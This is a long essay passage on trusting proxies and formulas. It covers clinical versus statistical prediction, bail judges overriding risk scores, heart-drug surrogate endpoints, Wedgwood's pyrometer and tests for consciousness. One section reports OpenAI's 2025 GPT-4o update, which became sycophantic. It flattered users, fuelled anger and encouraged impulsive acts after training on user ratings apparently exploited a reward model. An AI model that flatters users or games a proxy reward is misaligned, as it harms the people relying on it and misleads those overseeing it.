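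A sleeping pill that improves a depressed patient's Hamilton score is a broken-leg case in this sense. If a programme works by giving people a contentment drug, that fact is rare, obvious and absent from the score's data, but mental-state theorists and their critics disagree about whether it is decisive.

### A century of comparisons

The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. He then compared the totals with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the parole board:

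| | Right about men expected to keep parole | Right about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The formula did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns, though it only just matched the better one. The psychiatrists had an advantage because they could answer "uncertain", while the formula made a prediction about every man.

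William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians in 2000. In Recht's summary, formulas did clearly better in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in fewer than 6%. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl puts the clinicians' share at "not more than 5 percent", a difference of a study or two. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. They did better in 52% of those comparisons, and clinicians did better in 10%.

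So a formula is usually the safer choice, but a tie is almost as common as a win.

People often supply the information that makes a formula work. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of Hodgkin's disease in which pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings hardly predicted how long patients lived. A formula that combined the pathologists' nine feature ratings did modestly better. The pathologists had evidently seen relevant features on the slides but had not combined them well.

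Most of these studies compare a person working alone with a formula working alone, but the ministry's official would see the score first and then decide whether to depart from it. Dawes and colleagues report a few experiments of that kind, in which people who tried to improve on a formula usually did worse than the formula alone. In one, researchers told people, correctly, that the baseball player whose team finished higher had won a "most valuable player" award 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. People averaged fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. An earlier experiment with experts in psychiatric diagnosis had the same result.

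Robyn Dawes also tested whether a formula for screening graduate applicants was missing special cases. He told his colleagues on an admissions committee at Oregon that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then secretly added any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant with a special strength below the cut-off, there was another above it with a comparable one, so these strengths weren't "broken legs", the rare facts that justify overriding a formula. A weakness of the test is that it measured the committee's opinion of the applicants rather than how they would have done as students.

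Clinicians have beaten formulas mainly when they had more information. In one intensive-care study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Its successor, APACHE-III, then predicted survival better than doctors did. Dawes and colleagues suggest that researchers can often put what a clinician notices into the formula, which then does at least as well as the clinician. They also cite a study of business forecasting that recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because managers had information that the models lacked. Forecasters have found this equal weighting hard to beat.

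### What bail judges do with a risk score

Courts provide a much larger record of overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A formula grades each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommends detention at 6.

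A 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges went against the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the formula recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge may override the formula because she is stricter or more lenient, which is not evidence about her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the formula at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

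Judges are hard to compare with the formula because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The formula would also have released 80, including only 70 of the people the judge released, and nine of those 70 committed misconduct. The judge jailed the other ten. If all ten would have behaved well, the formula's rate would be 11%, and if none would have, it would be 24%. Under extreme assumptions like these, the share of the city's judges who do worse than the formula could be anything from 0% to 98%.

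Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by using the fact that the court assigns judges by shift. Among defendants arrested at the same place and time, it is close to chance who gets which judge, so different judges see similar people. The estimate then has three steps:

1. Take all the defendants at or below some risk score. For each judge, plot the share she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
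2. Fit a straight line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how often the whole group would commit misconduct, including the people whom stricter judges jailed.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, and compare each judge with the formula at the score that matches her release rate.

If the line gives 13% for the 80 lowest-scoring defendants in the example, the judge's 15% is two percentage points worse than the formula. This method extrapolates beyond the observed cases, but only a short way, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the formula.

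Their main estimate is 90%, with a standard error of 6 points. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The standard error there is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

One comparison in the paper suggests that the judges were jailing the safer defendants. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants they released, but the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the ones they jailed would have had a rate of about 9%. The estimate for all defendants is uncertain by a couple of points, so the conclusion that the judges jailed safer people could be wrong, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the judges to look skilled.

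Judges overrode the formula in nearly a fifth of cases, far more often than "broken legs", the rare facts that justify an override, should occur. Some overrides only reflect a different view of how many people to release, but the results suggest that judges often treated weak or irrelevant facts as decisive.

### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges did better than the formula when they overrode it. Luck doesn't seem to explain this. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after allowing for noise.

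The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, politics and legal training didn't distinguish them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That was the only one of eight characteristics that was statistically significant, and only barely, so it could easily be a coincidence.

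The outcome seems to depend on how judges use information that the formula lacks. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the formula's data alone. The better judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their own decisions would have done, and the other judges did worse. Dawes and colleagues reported earlier research which found that the part of an expert's judgement that a simple formula can't reproduce is unrelated to accuracy. In the bail court, that part appears to improve the decisions of a few judges and worsen those of the rest.

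The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the file, such as that the defendant might threaten a witness. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release.

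Most of this information was on paper. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so the better judges were not relying on facial expressions. A future formula could perhaps use the same facts, as APACHE-III may have used what doctors noticed.

These differences are only suggestive. Results for individual judges are so noisy that Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group if the probability that she did worse than the formula was below 90%, so some judges in that group probably did worse.

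Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every court, because the best judges improve on the formula while most would do better to follow it. That is reasonable if the court can tell the two groups apart. The researchers had an average of about 610 cases per judge, which was enough to estimate the share of good judges but seldom enough to identify one reliably. The ministry has only forty programmes, so it cannot find out which of its officials to trust with an override.

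Most of the other records that Angelova and colleagues cite also count against overrides. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

### An update that felt "slightly" off

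In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, when the numbers were good but its testers were uneasy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks such an update. It runs the model on sets of test questions and checks for safety problems. Experts also talk to the model at length, in what staff call "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, the company gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

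The test questions and the A/B test gave good results, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI launched the update, finishing on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

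OpenAI traces the problem to training. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, calls this partly ordinary over-optimisation. He thinks OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it proved too easy to exploit. This is a guess from outside the company, but it fits the experiments in which a model learns to score well with a proxy judge. He also explains why OpenAI overruled the testers. It had perhaps a hundred or more signals to look at, and engineers who spend their careers raising measured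 scores find it hard to trust a feeling over those scores.

The testers may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users. Three employees told them the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If so, OpenAI overruled people who had identified the problem, which is harder to excuse than overruling people who had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

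Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the model daily. OpenAI had good reason not to count every return visit as a benefit. In its earlier study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

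OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

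Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. Neither account mentions testers objecting to the March version, so the testers may have missed a milder case of the same fault.

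### Whose outcome counts

The bail study makes overriding a formula look foolish, while the GPT-4o case makes it look wise. The most important difference is how each defines success. Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost automatically from scoring predictions on average. Suppose that everyone has agreed on a penalty $S(p, y)$ for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, which is either 0 or 1. Group people by their recorded data $x$. Let $n_x$ be the number of people in a group, $q_x$ the share of them with outcome 1, and $N$ the total number of people. The average penalty is then

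$$\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\,\Big[q_x\,S(p_x, 1) + (1 - q_x)\,S(p_x, 0)\Big].$$

For a fixed penalty, the best prediction for each group depends only on the rate $q_x$. If the penalty is the squared error $(p - y)^2$, the best prediction is $q_x$ itself. So the ideal predictor looks up past rates, as a statistical formula does. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best procedure, and he describes the contest as rigged.

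The argument goes a little too far because it assumes that the person and the formula have the same data. Someone who can also see broken legs can divide the groups more finely and get a lower average penalty, just as the observer of the hundred professors went from 90 correct predictions to 92. Yet people with extra information have often done worse than formulas. Dawes and colleagues describe parole interviewers in Pennsylvania who had met each prisoner and knew his record. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any kind of parole failure, while a formula using three facts from the record reached 0.22. The formula was weak, but the scoring rule doesn't explain why it did better than the interviewers.

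Recht is right about the choice of outcome. In the bail study, the law specifies the outcome, and Angelova and colleagues could check whether judges were pursuing something else. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the formula. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. But if the law had also required judges to consider a defendant's children or job, a lower misconduct rate would no longer prove that the formula had decided better.

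Flattery scores well on all of OpenAI's metrics, which were ratings, preferences and return visits. If someone had scored the expert testers against the A/B test, as Meehl's studies scored clinicians against outcomes, the testers would have been wrong. They look right only by a different standard, which includes OpenAI's published rules against sycophancy and users' complaints after the launch. Whether it was good that users in the A/B test were pleased was part of what was in doubt, much as it is with people who have taken the contentment drug.

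The formula studies also mostly cover cases within the range the formula was built for. The city had tested its risk score on its own defendants and updated it several times. When the pandemic came in March 2020, the city temporarily stopped using the formula, and the study's data end there. The bail data therefore provide almost no evidence of how judges and the formula compare when circumstances change abruptly. Recht notes that statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and that neither the clinician nor the formula has a good basis for predicting cases completely unlike past ones.

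### Holding a decision instead of reversing it

Meehl's standard would have told OpenAI to launch. A feeling that something is slightly off is neither plain nor decisive. But Meehl's example involves replacing one prediction with its opposite, and OpenAI could have simply waited. With some invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the updates that pass every test are bad, and that testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a bad update as about a good one. Their unease then raises the chance that the update is bad from 5% to about 14%. Let a good update be worth 1 unit and a bad one cost 4, and suppose that a further check costing 0.3 would settle the matter:

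| Chance that the update is bad | Launch now | Check first | Scrap the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 14% | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0 |

The update is still probably fine, so it would be a mistake to scrap it because the testers are uneasy. But their unease is reason enough to check it before launching. A hunch can justify delaying a decision even when it is too weak to justify reversing it. Bail judges can seldom delay, because the defendant would have to wait in jail.

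Testers also have to check for the right fault, so it matters whether they had named sycophancy. Testing for it was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a suitable test in 2022.

### One failure gives no rate

Lambert quotes the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". The GPT-4o case is known because the launch failed in public, so it can't show that anecdotes are usually right. Estimating how often testers' unease is correct would also require information about updates that made testers uneasy but turned out well, and about bad updates that nobody objected to. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and has not published what the testers thought of each. If testers feel that something is slightly off about most new models, their unease in April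 was weak evidence that the update was bad.

OpenAI could find out by having testers write down their verdicts and reasons before they see any metrics. Someone would then have to judge each update by a standard other than the A/B test, perhaps by reading a random sample of conversations for the faults the testers named. Meehl likewise demanded that someone count the hunches, but he would have checked them against the outcome the formula predicted. With five updates a year, OpenAI would learn slowly unless testers also rated the many candidate versions that a company builds but never releases.

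## Proxies carried into new territory: heart drugs, furnaces and tests for consciousness

OpenAI found out within two days that its metrics were misleading, because users could see the flattery. People who use a proxy outside the region where it was checked often wait much longer to learn whether it failed. Heart doctors in the 1980s had to wait for a trial that counted deaths. People who measured furnace temperatures waited decades, and even then they could only compare instruments with one another. Researchers who test brain-injured patients, animals or AI systems for consciousness may never find out whether their tests were right.

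### Drugs that stopped the extra beats

Many people who survive a heart attack develop extra, irregular heartbeats. People with such arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of death from heart complications, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996). Several new drugs, including encainide and flecainide, stopped the extra beats, and doctors concluded that the drugs would also save lives. Many of them thought this so obvious that a trial would be unethical, according to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

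The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. But Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, writes that doctors had also begun using them for benign extra beats, and that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs would worsen a patient's arrhythmia. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

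The sceptics got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial or CAST. It enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Only the 75% whose extra beats went away entered the main comparison, in which chance decided who got a drug and who got a placebo. After an average of ten months, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Their final count, in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers a few more patients:

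| Cause of death | On drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart trouble | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with twenty such patients could hardly have noticed, since people with damaged hearts sometimes die anyway. The usual warning signs (fainting, heart failure and dangerous but non-fatal rhythms) were no more common on the drugs than on placebo. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, add that earlier records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs had shown no sign of the danger. Clinical experience was therefore misleading in the same way as the surrogate.

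Pratt and Moye also noticed that the placebo group's rate of death from arrhythmia was as low as earlier trials had found in survivors with no arrhythmia. Perhaps patients whose extra beats respond to a drug are healthier to begin with. If so, the fourfold risk never applied to the people in the trial, and doctors were using the proxy outside the region where it had been checked even before the drugs did any harm.

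The investigators went on to test a third drug, moricizine. They stopped that trial early too, because too many patients died of heart trouble in their first two weeks on the drug, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both trials. Even after the final count, nobody knew how encainide and flecainide had killed people.

### Why a correlation wasn't enough

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 heart-attack survivors have a badly scarred heart (all figures here are invented). The scarring gives them a 12% risk of dying within a year, and 80% of them have extra heartbeats. The other 800 have a 3% risk, and 10% of them have extra beats. About 9% of the patients with extra beats will then die within the year, compared with 3.5% of the rest, so the beats predict death quite well. But a drug that stops the beats without healing the scars will save nobody. If the drug also raises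 each patient's risk by two percentage points, giving it to all 240 patients with extra beats will kill about five of them.

The statistician Ross Prentice worked out what would make a surrogate safe to use. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the outcome that patients care about. The surrogate has to correlate with the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect:

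$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

The second condition is that two patients with the same number of extra beats must face the same risk, whether or not a drug produced that number. Fleming and DeMets say that the correlation is usually easy to verify but this condition is not. Verifying it directly takes a trial in which researchers count deaths under the treatment, which is the trial doctors hoped to avoid. A bound based on the correlation doesn't help, because the correlation was measured in patients who weren't taking the drug.

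Fleming and DeMets describe four ways for a surrogate to fail:

- It may only mark the disease, as the extra beats mark a scarred heart in the example.
- The disease may do harm by several routes, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment may help by a route that the surrogate doesn't register, so that a good drug looks useless.
- The treatment may do something else to the body that has nothing to do with the disease.

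The diabetes drug rosiglitazone may be an example of a proxy that failed outside the region where it was checked. Regulators approved it because it lowered blood sugar. About ten years later, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, larger and longer studies found that it did not reduce patients' cardiovascular risk and put more of them in hospital with heart failure.

The same surrogate can also be reliable for one treatment and misleading for another. Fleming and DeMets cite a review of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

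Statisticians therefore look for two kinds of association, which *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes. At the individual level, patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The extra beats had only the individual-level association, while blood pressure has both. A companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, quotes a trial report that justified using blood pressure by citing 123 earlier trials with 613,815 participants, in which strokes, heart failure and deaths fell in proportion to the drop in blood pressure. In chronic kidney disease, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* finds similarly strong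 support for using the rate at which patients lose kidney function as a surrogate.

The welfare ministry has better evidence than the doctors who prescribed encainide had, because in each of its forty programmes it compared a change in the score with a change in people's lives. But Fleming and DeMets thought that blood pressure, though reliable for low-dose diuretics, might still be misleading for a new class of drug that lowered it by another mechanism. The same concern applies to the contentment drug, which works very differently from the forty programmes.

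### How often a good surrogate result came true

Fleming and DeMets picked cases that had gone wrong, so their review can't give a failure rate. A search of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA* for 1990 to 2011 comes closer. It found 220 cardiovascular trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint, and 59 of these had a later trial that measured clinical outcomes. Some of the cells below come from subtraction, on the assumption that the follow-ups not otherwise described were negative both times:

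| | Later trial found a benefit | Later trial found none | No later trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trial positive (157) | 24 | 20 | 113 |
| Surrogate trial not positive (63) | 3 | 12 | 48 |

A positive surrogate result was correct 24 times out of 44, or 55%. A disappointing one was misleading only 3 times out of 15. The surrogates were much like the depression test that never misses a case but raises many false alarms. They were positive for 24 of the 27 treatments that turned out to help, but also for 20 of the 32 that didn't. A drug company could reasonably use them to decide which treatments to drop, but a doctor should want stronger evidence before prescribing one.

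The 55% may be far from the true rate, because the 59 were not a random sample. Outcome trials are slow and expensive, so a company is likelier to pay for one when it expects the treatment to succeed. That would make the followed-up treatments better than average. Sceptics can have the opposite effect by insisting on trials of treatments they distrust, as they did with CAST. Companies usually drop a drug that fails on the surrogate unless they have another reason for hope, so the three that failed on it but later succeeded may also be unusual. The rate would be 87% if outcome trials confirmed all 113 untested positives, and 15% if they confirmed none. A surrogate trial can also be right about a modest benefit that the later trial was too small to detect.

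Surrogates may also exaggerate the size of a benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome find benefits more than 40% larger than trials with outcomes that patients notice. The two groups of trials tested different treatments, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to discount benefits measured with a surrogate.

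A treatment's effect on nonfatal heart attacks, serious as they are, may be a poor guide to its effect on deaths. *Assessment of Nonfatal Myocardial Infarction as a Surrogate* (O'Fee, Deych and colleagues, 2021) compared trials of treatments for coronary artery disease and found that effects on nonfatal heart attacks explained about 2% of the variation in effects on mortality. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that the share rose with length of follow-up, from 0.4% in trials that lasted two to four years to 6% in those of four to six years and 30% in longer ones, where the confidence interval ran from 1% to 55%.

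A low figure like this is weaker evidence against the surrogate than it looks. Few patients die in a short trial, so the measured effect on deaths depends heavily on chance. If only a quarter of the variation in those measurements reflected real differences between trials, even a perfect surrogate could explain no more than 25% of it. O'Fee and colleagues conclude that the trials don't establish nonfatal heart attacks as a surrogate for mortality, which leaves open the possibility that they are one.

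High figures also need careful interpretation. In *Correlation Between Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction, Mortality, and Quality of Life*, heart attacks around the time of a coronary procedure explained 72% of the variation in deaths from all causes across 12 trials, but only 31% of the variation in cardiac deaths across nine. If heart damage is the link, heart attacks should explain more of the variation in cardiac deaths than in deaths from all causes. Part of the 72% is probably due to chance, because there were so few trials.

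Regulators sometimes approve a drug before they know whether it helps patients. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although researchers had stopped two trials early when patients seemed unlikely to benefit. Three members of an FDA committee resigned. Medicare, the US health plan for older people, then agreed to pay for the drug only for patients enrolled in trials, as *A call for better reporting of trials using surrogate primary endpoints* describes. This rule hedged against the drug not working and also produced evidence, since each patient Medicare paid for added to the record of outcomes.

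### Below the point where mercury freezes

A thermometer can't be checked by counting deaths, as a heart drug can. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang wrote a book about how people came to trust thermometers. NYU's lecture notes, *Inventing Temperature*, follow its chapter on extreme heat and cold.

Between 1733 and 1743 Johann Gmelin recorded temperatures in Siberia as low as −120 °F (−84 °C). Those readings were too low because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen, and mercury shrinks when it freezes. Gmelin wrote that the thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. Joseph Adam Braun saw frozen mercury in St Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60, after cooling it in a mixture of snow and nitric acid.

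Thomas Hutchins measured mercury's freezing point at Fort Albany in 1781–82 by chilling a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The mercury in the cylinder froze first, so the thermometer was still working when it showed −40 °F (−40 °C). His figure assumed that mercury shrinks evenly down to its freezing point. Jean-André De Luc had argued that mercury, unlike alcohol, does shrink evenly, but a mercury thermometer can't test that.

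In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. He checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer in a very cold paste of dry ice and acid. It put the freezing point at −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Expanding air, expanding alcohol and an electric current have little in common, so the instruments were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount. Mercury actually freezes at about −39 °C, so the readings were still slightly off.

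### Wedgwood's clay

Mercury boils far below the temperatures of a potter's kiln, so a mercury thermometer could not measure them. In 1782 Josiah Wedgwood proposed using the shrinkage of clay when it is fired. According to Embleton, an archivist at the Royal Society, a piece of unfired clay fitted the widest part of a tapering brass gauge. After firing, the shrunken piece slid further along the gauge, and the potter read the heat in degrees Wedgwood.

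Other people wanted to know what these degrees meant in Fahrenheit. No temperature suited both instruments, so Wedgwood used the expansion of a piece of silver as a bridge. Its lower range overlapped with mercury and its upper range with clay. He concluded that his zero was 1,077 °F and that each of his degrees was worth 130 of Fahrenheit's:

$$F = 1077 + 130\,W.$$

Silver melted at 28 degrees Wedgwood, which comes to 4,717 °F, or about 2,600 °C. The modern value is 962 °C. Critics thought that he had set both his starting point and the size of his degrees too high, and a revised conversion roughly halved the numbers. All temperatures here are in Celsius:

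| Melting point of | Clay reading (°W) | Wedgwood's conversion | Revised conversion | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28, later 22 | 2,600 | 1,030 | 962 |
| Copper | 27 | 2,530 | 1,210 | 1,084 |
| Gold | 32 | 2,890 | 1,380 | 1,064 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 9,970 | 4,810 | about 1,150–1,200 |

The revision nearly corrects silver but leaves cast iron far off. A line through the modern values for silver and cast iron would be within about 125 °C of the values for copper and gold. But it would put the zero of the clay scale, where red heat becomes visible in daylight, at about 900 °C instead of about 560 °C, so no straight line fits the whole scale. Each degree Wedgwood corresponds to roughly 14 to 18 °C between visible red heat and the melting of silver, but only about 2 °C between silver and cast iron. The clay shrank much more per degree at higher temperatures. Wedgwood could not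 see this, because he had fixed his line where the silver met each scale and then extended it. His readings also put gold above copper, although copper melts at a slightly higher temperature.

The instrument was still useful to Wedgwood, who reported that it met his expectations in his own factory. A potter who wants to fire today's jugs as hot as last month's only needs the clay to shrink by the same amount each time, whereas converting that shrinkage to degrees Fahrenheit involved a much stronger claim.

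### What made the rivals believable

Wedgwood's critics instead timed how long hot objects took to cool, measured how much ice the objects melted, or measured the expansion of air or platinum. Each method rested on an assumption that nobody had checked at such high temperatures, for instance that platinum expands evenly. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks that each method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's clay, and that their main strength was that their results agreed.

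These methods agreed only roughly. Their estimates of silver's melting point ranged from about 540 to 1,220 °C, though most fell between 920 and 1,030 °C. Their estimates for cast iron ranged from about 870 to 1,900 °C. But clay gave temperatures so far from all of these estimates that even rough agreement among them was enough to reject it.

Chang names two conditions for extending a measure into a new domain. The first, conformity, requires the new standard to respect any meaning the concept already has there. A thermometer that gave a higher reading for dull red iron than for white-hot iron would fail this condition. The second, overlap, requires the old and new standards to give consistent results wherever both work. Wedgwood's scale met both conditions, at least roughly, with silver as the link between it and the older scale. But it did not agree with independent methods at higher temperatures.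 Chang calls such agreement mutual grounding. He admits that it is circular as a justification, since the platinum and ice methods are each used to support the other. He offers it as a way of building knowledge step by step, and borrows Otto Neurath's picture of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea.

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it, so distance in light years and distance in metres are strictly different concepts. On his view, Wedgwood had no fact to get wrong, because heat measured by clay and heat measured by mercury were different things. Chang replies that people had good reason to think the same property was present in the kiln, because hot things still behaved in familiar ways there. A ministry that extends its score to the contentment drug needs a similar reason. Mental-state theorists have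 one, since they think contentment is what matters. Their critics think the ordinary meaning of a good life stops applying somewhere before a score of 9.6.

The plan to bridge the gap with talking therapy and antidepressants could also go wrong in the way Wedgwood's use of silver did. These treatments resemble ordinary programmes in some ways and the drug in others, just as silver worked with both mercury and clay. If long interviews agree with the score at only two or three points, the ministry could draw a straight line through them but couldn't tell whether the true relationship is curved.

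### Tests that begin with people who can answer

For consciousness there is no melting silver. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, define the target as whether it feels like something to be the system in question. Almost everyone agrees that healthy, awake adults are conscious, and they can describe their experience. Beyond them, researchers have proposed a range of tests, and each began with a particular kind of subject:

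| Test | What researchers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Command following | Ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis | Brain activity like a healthy person's |
| Perturbational complexity | Send a magnetic pulse into the brain | An electrical response as complex as in people who respond |
| Sniff test | Present pleasant and unpleasant smells | The patient takes in less air than with plain air |
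| Unlimited associative learning | Teach an animal about new, compound stimuli | It learns across a delay and can reverse what it learned |
| AI consciousness test | Question an AI system kept in isolation | It uses ideas about inner experience unprompted |

A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on who takes it. A patient who imagines playing tennis on request is very probably conscious, but many conscious patients will fail because they can't hear or understand the request. Bayne and colleagues think following commands might be a highly specific test for consciousness in humans but not in some AI systems, which follow commands whether or not they feel anything.

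In an invented example, a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that an unresponsive patient is conscious. A quarter of conscious patients pass the tennis test and 2% of unconscious ones do, so a pass raises the chance to about 76%. If the patient then fails a test of following a story, which half of conscious patients and 95% of unconscious ones fail, the chance drops to about 62%. The calculation can combine these conflicting results provided the tests err independently. But if a language model follows a command, and conscious and unconscious models would both do so every time, the result doesn't change the chance that the model is conscious.

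The 2% and the 25% are hard to estimate, because that requires a group of patients whose consciousness is known by some other means. As Bayne and colleagues say, anyone who had such means wouldn't need the test.

### Three ways to vouch for a test

Bayne and colleagues discuss three strategies. The most modest is to argue that a new test is a variant of one doctors already accept. For example, doctors take squeezing a hand when asked as a sign of consciousness, so they should also accept imagining tennis when asked. This argument works for patients similar to those for whom doctors already trust the hand-squeezing test, but it gives no reason to trust command following in an octopus or a language model.

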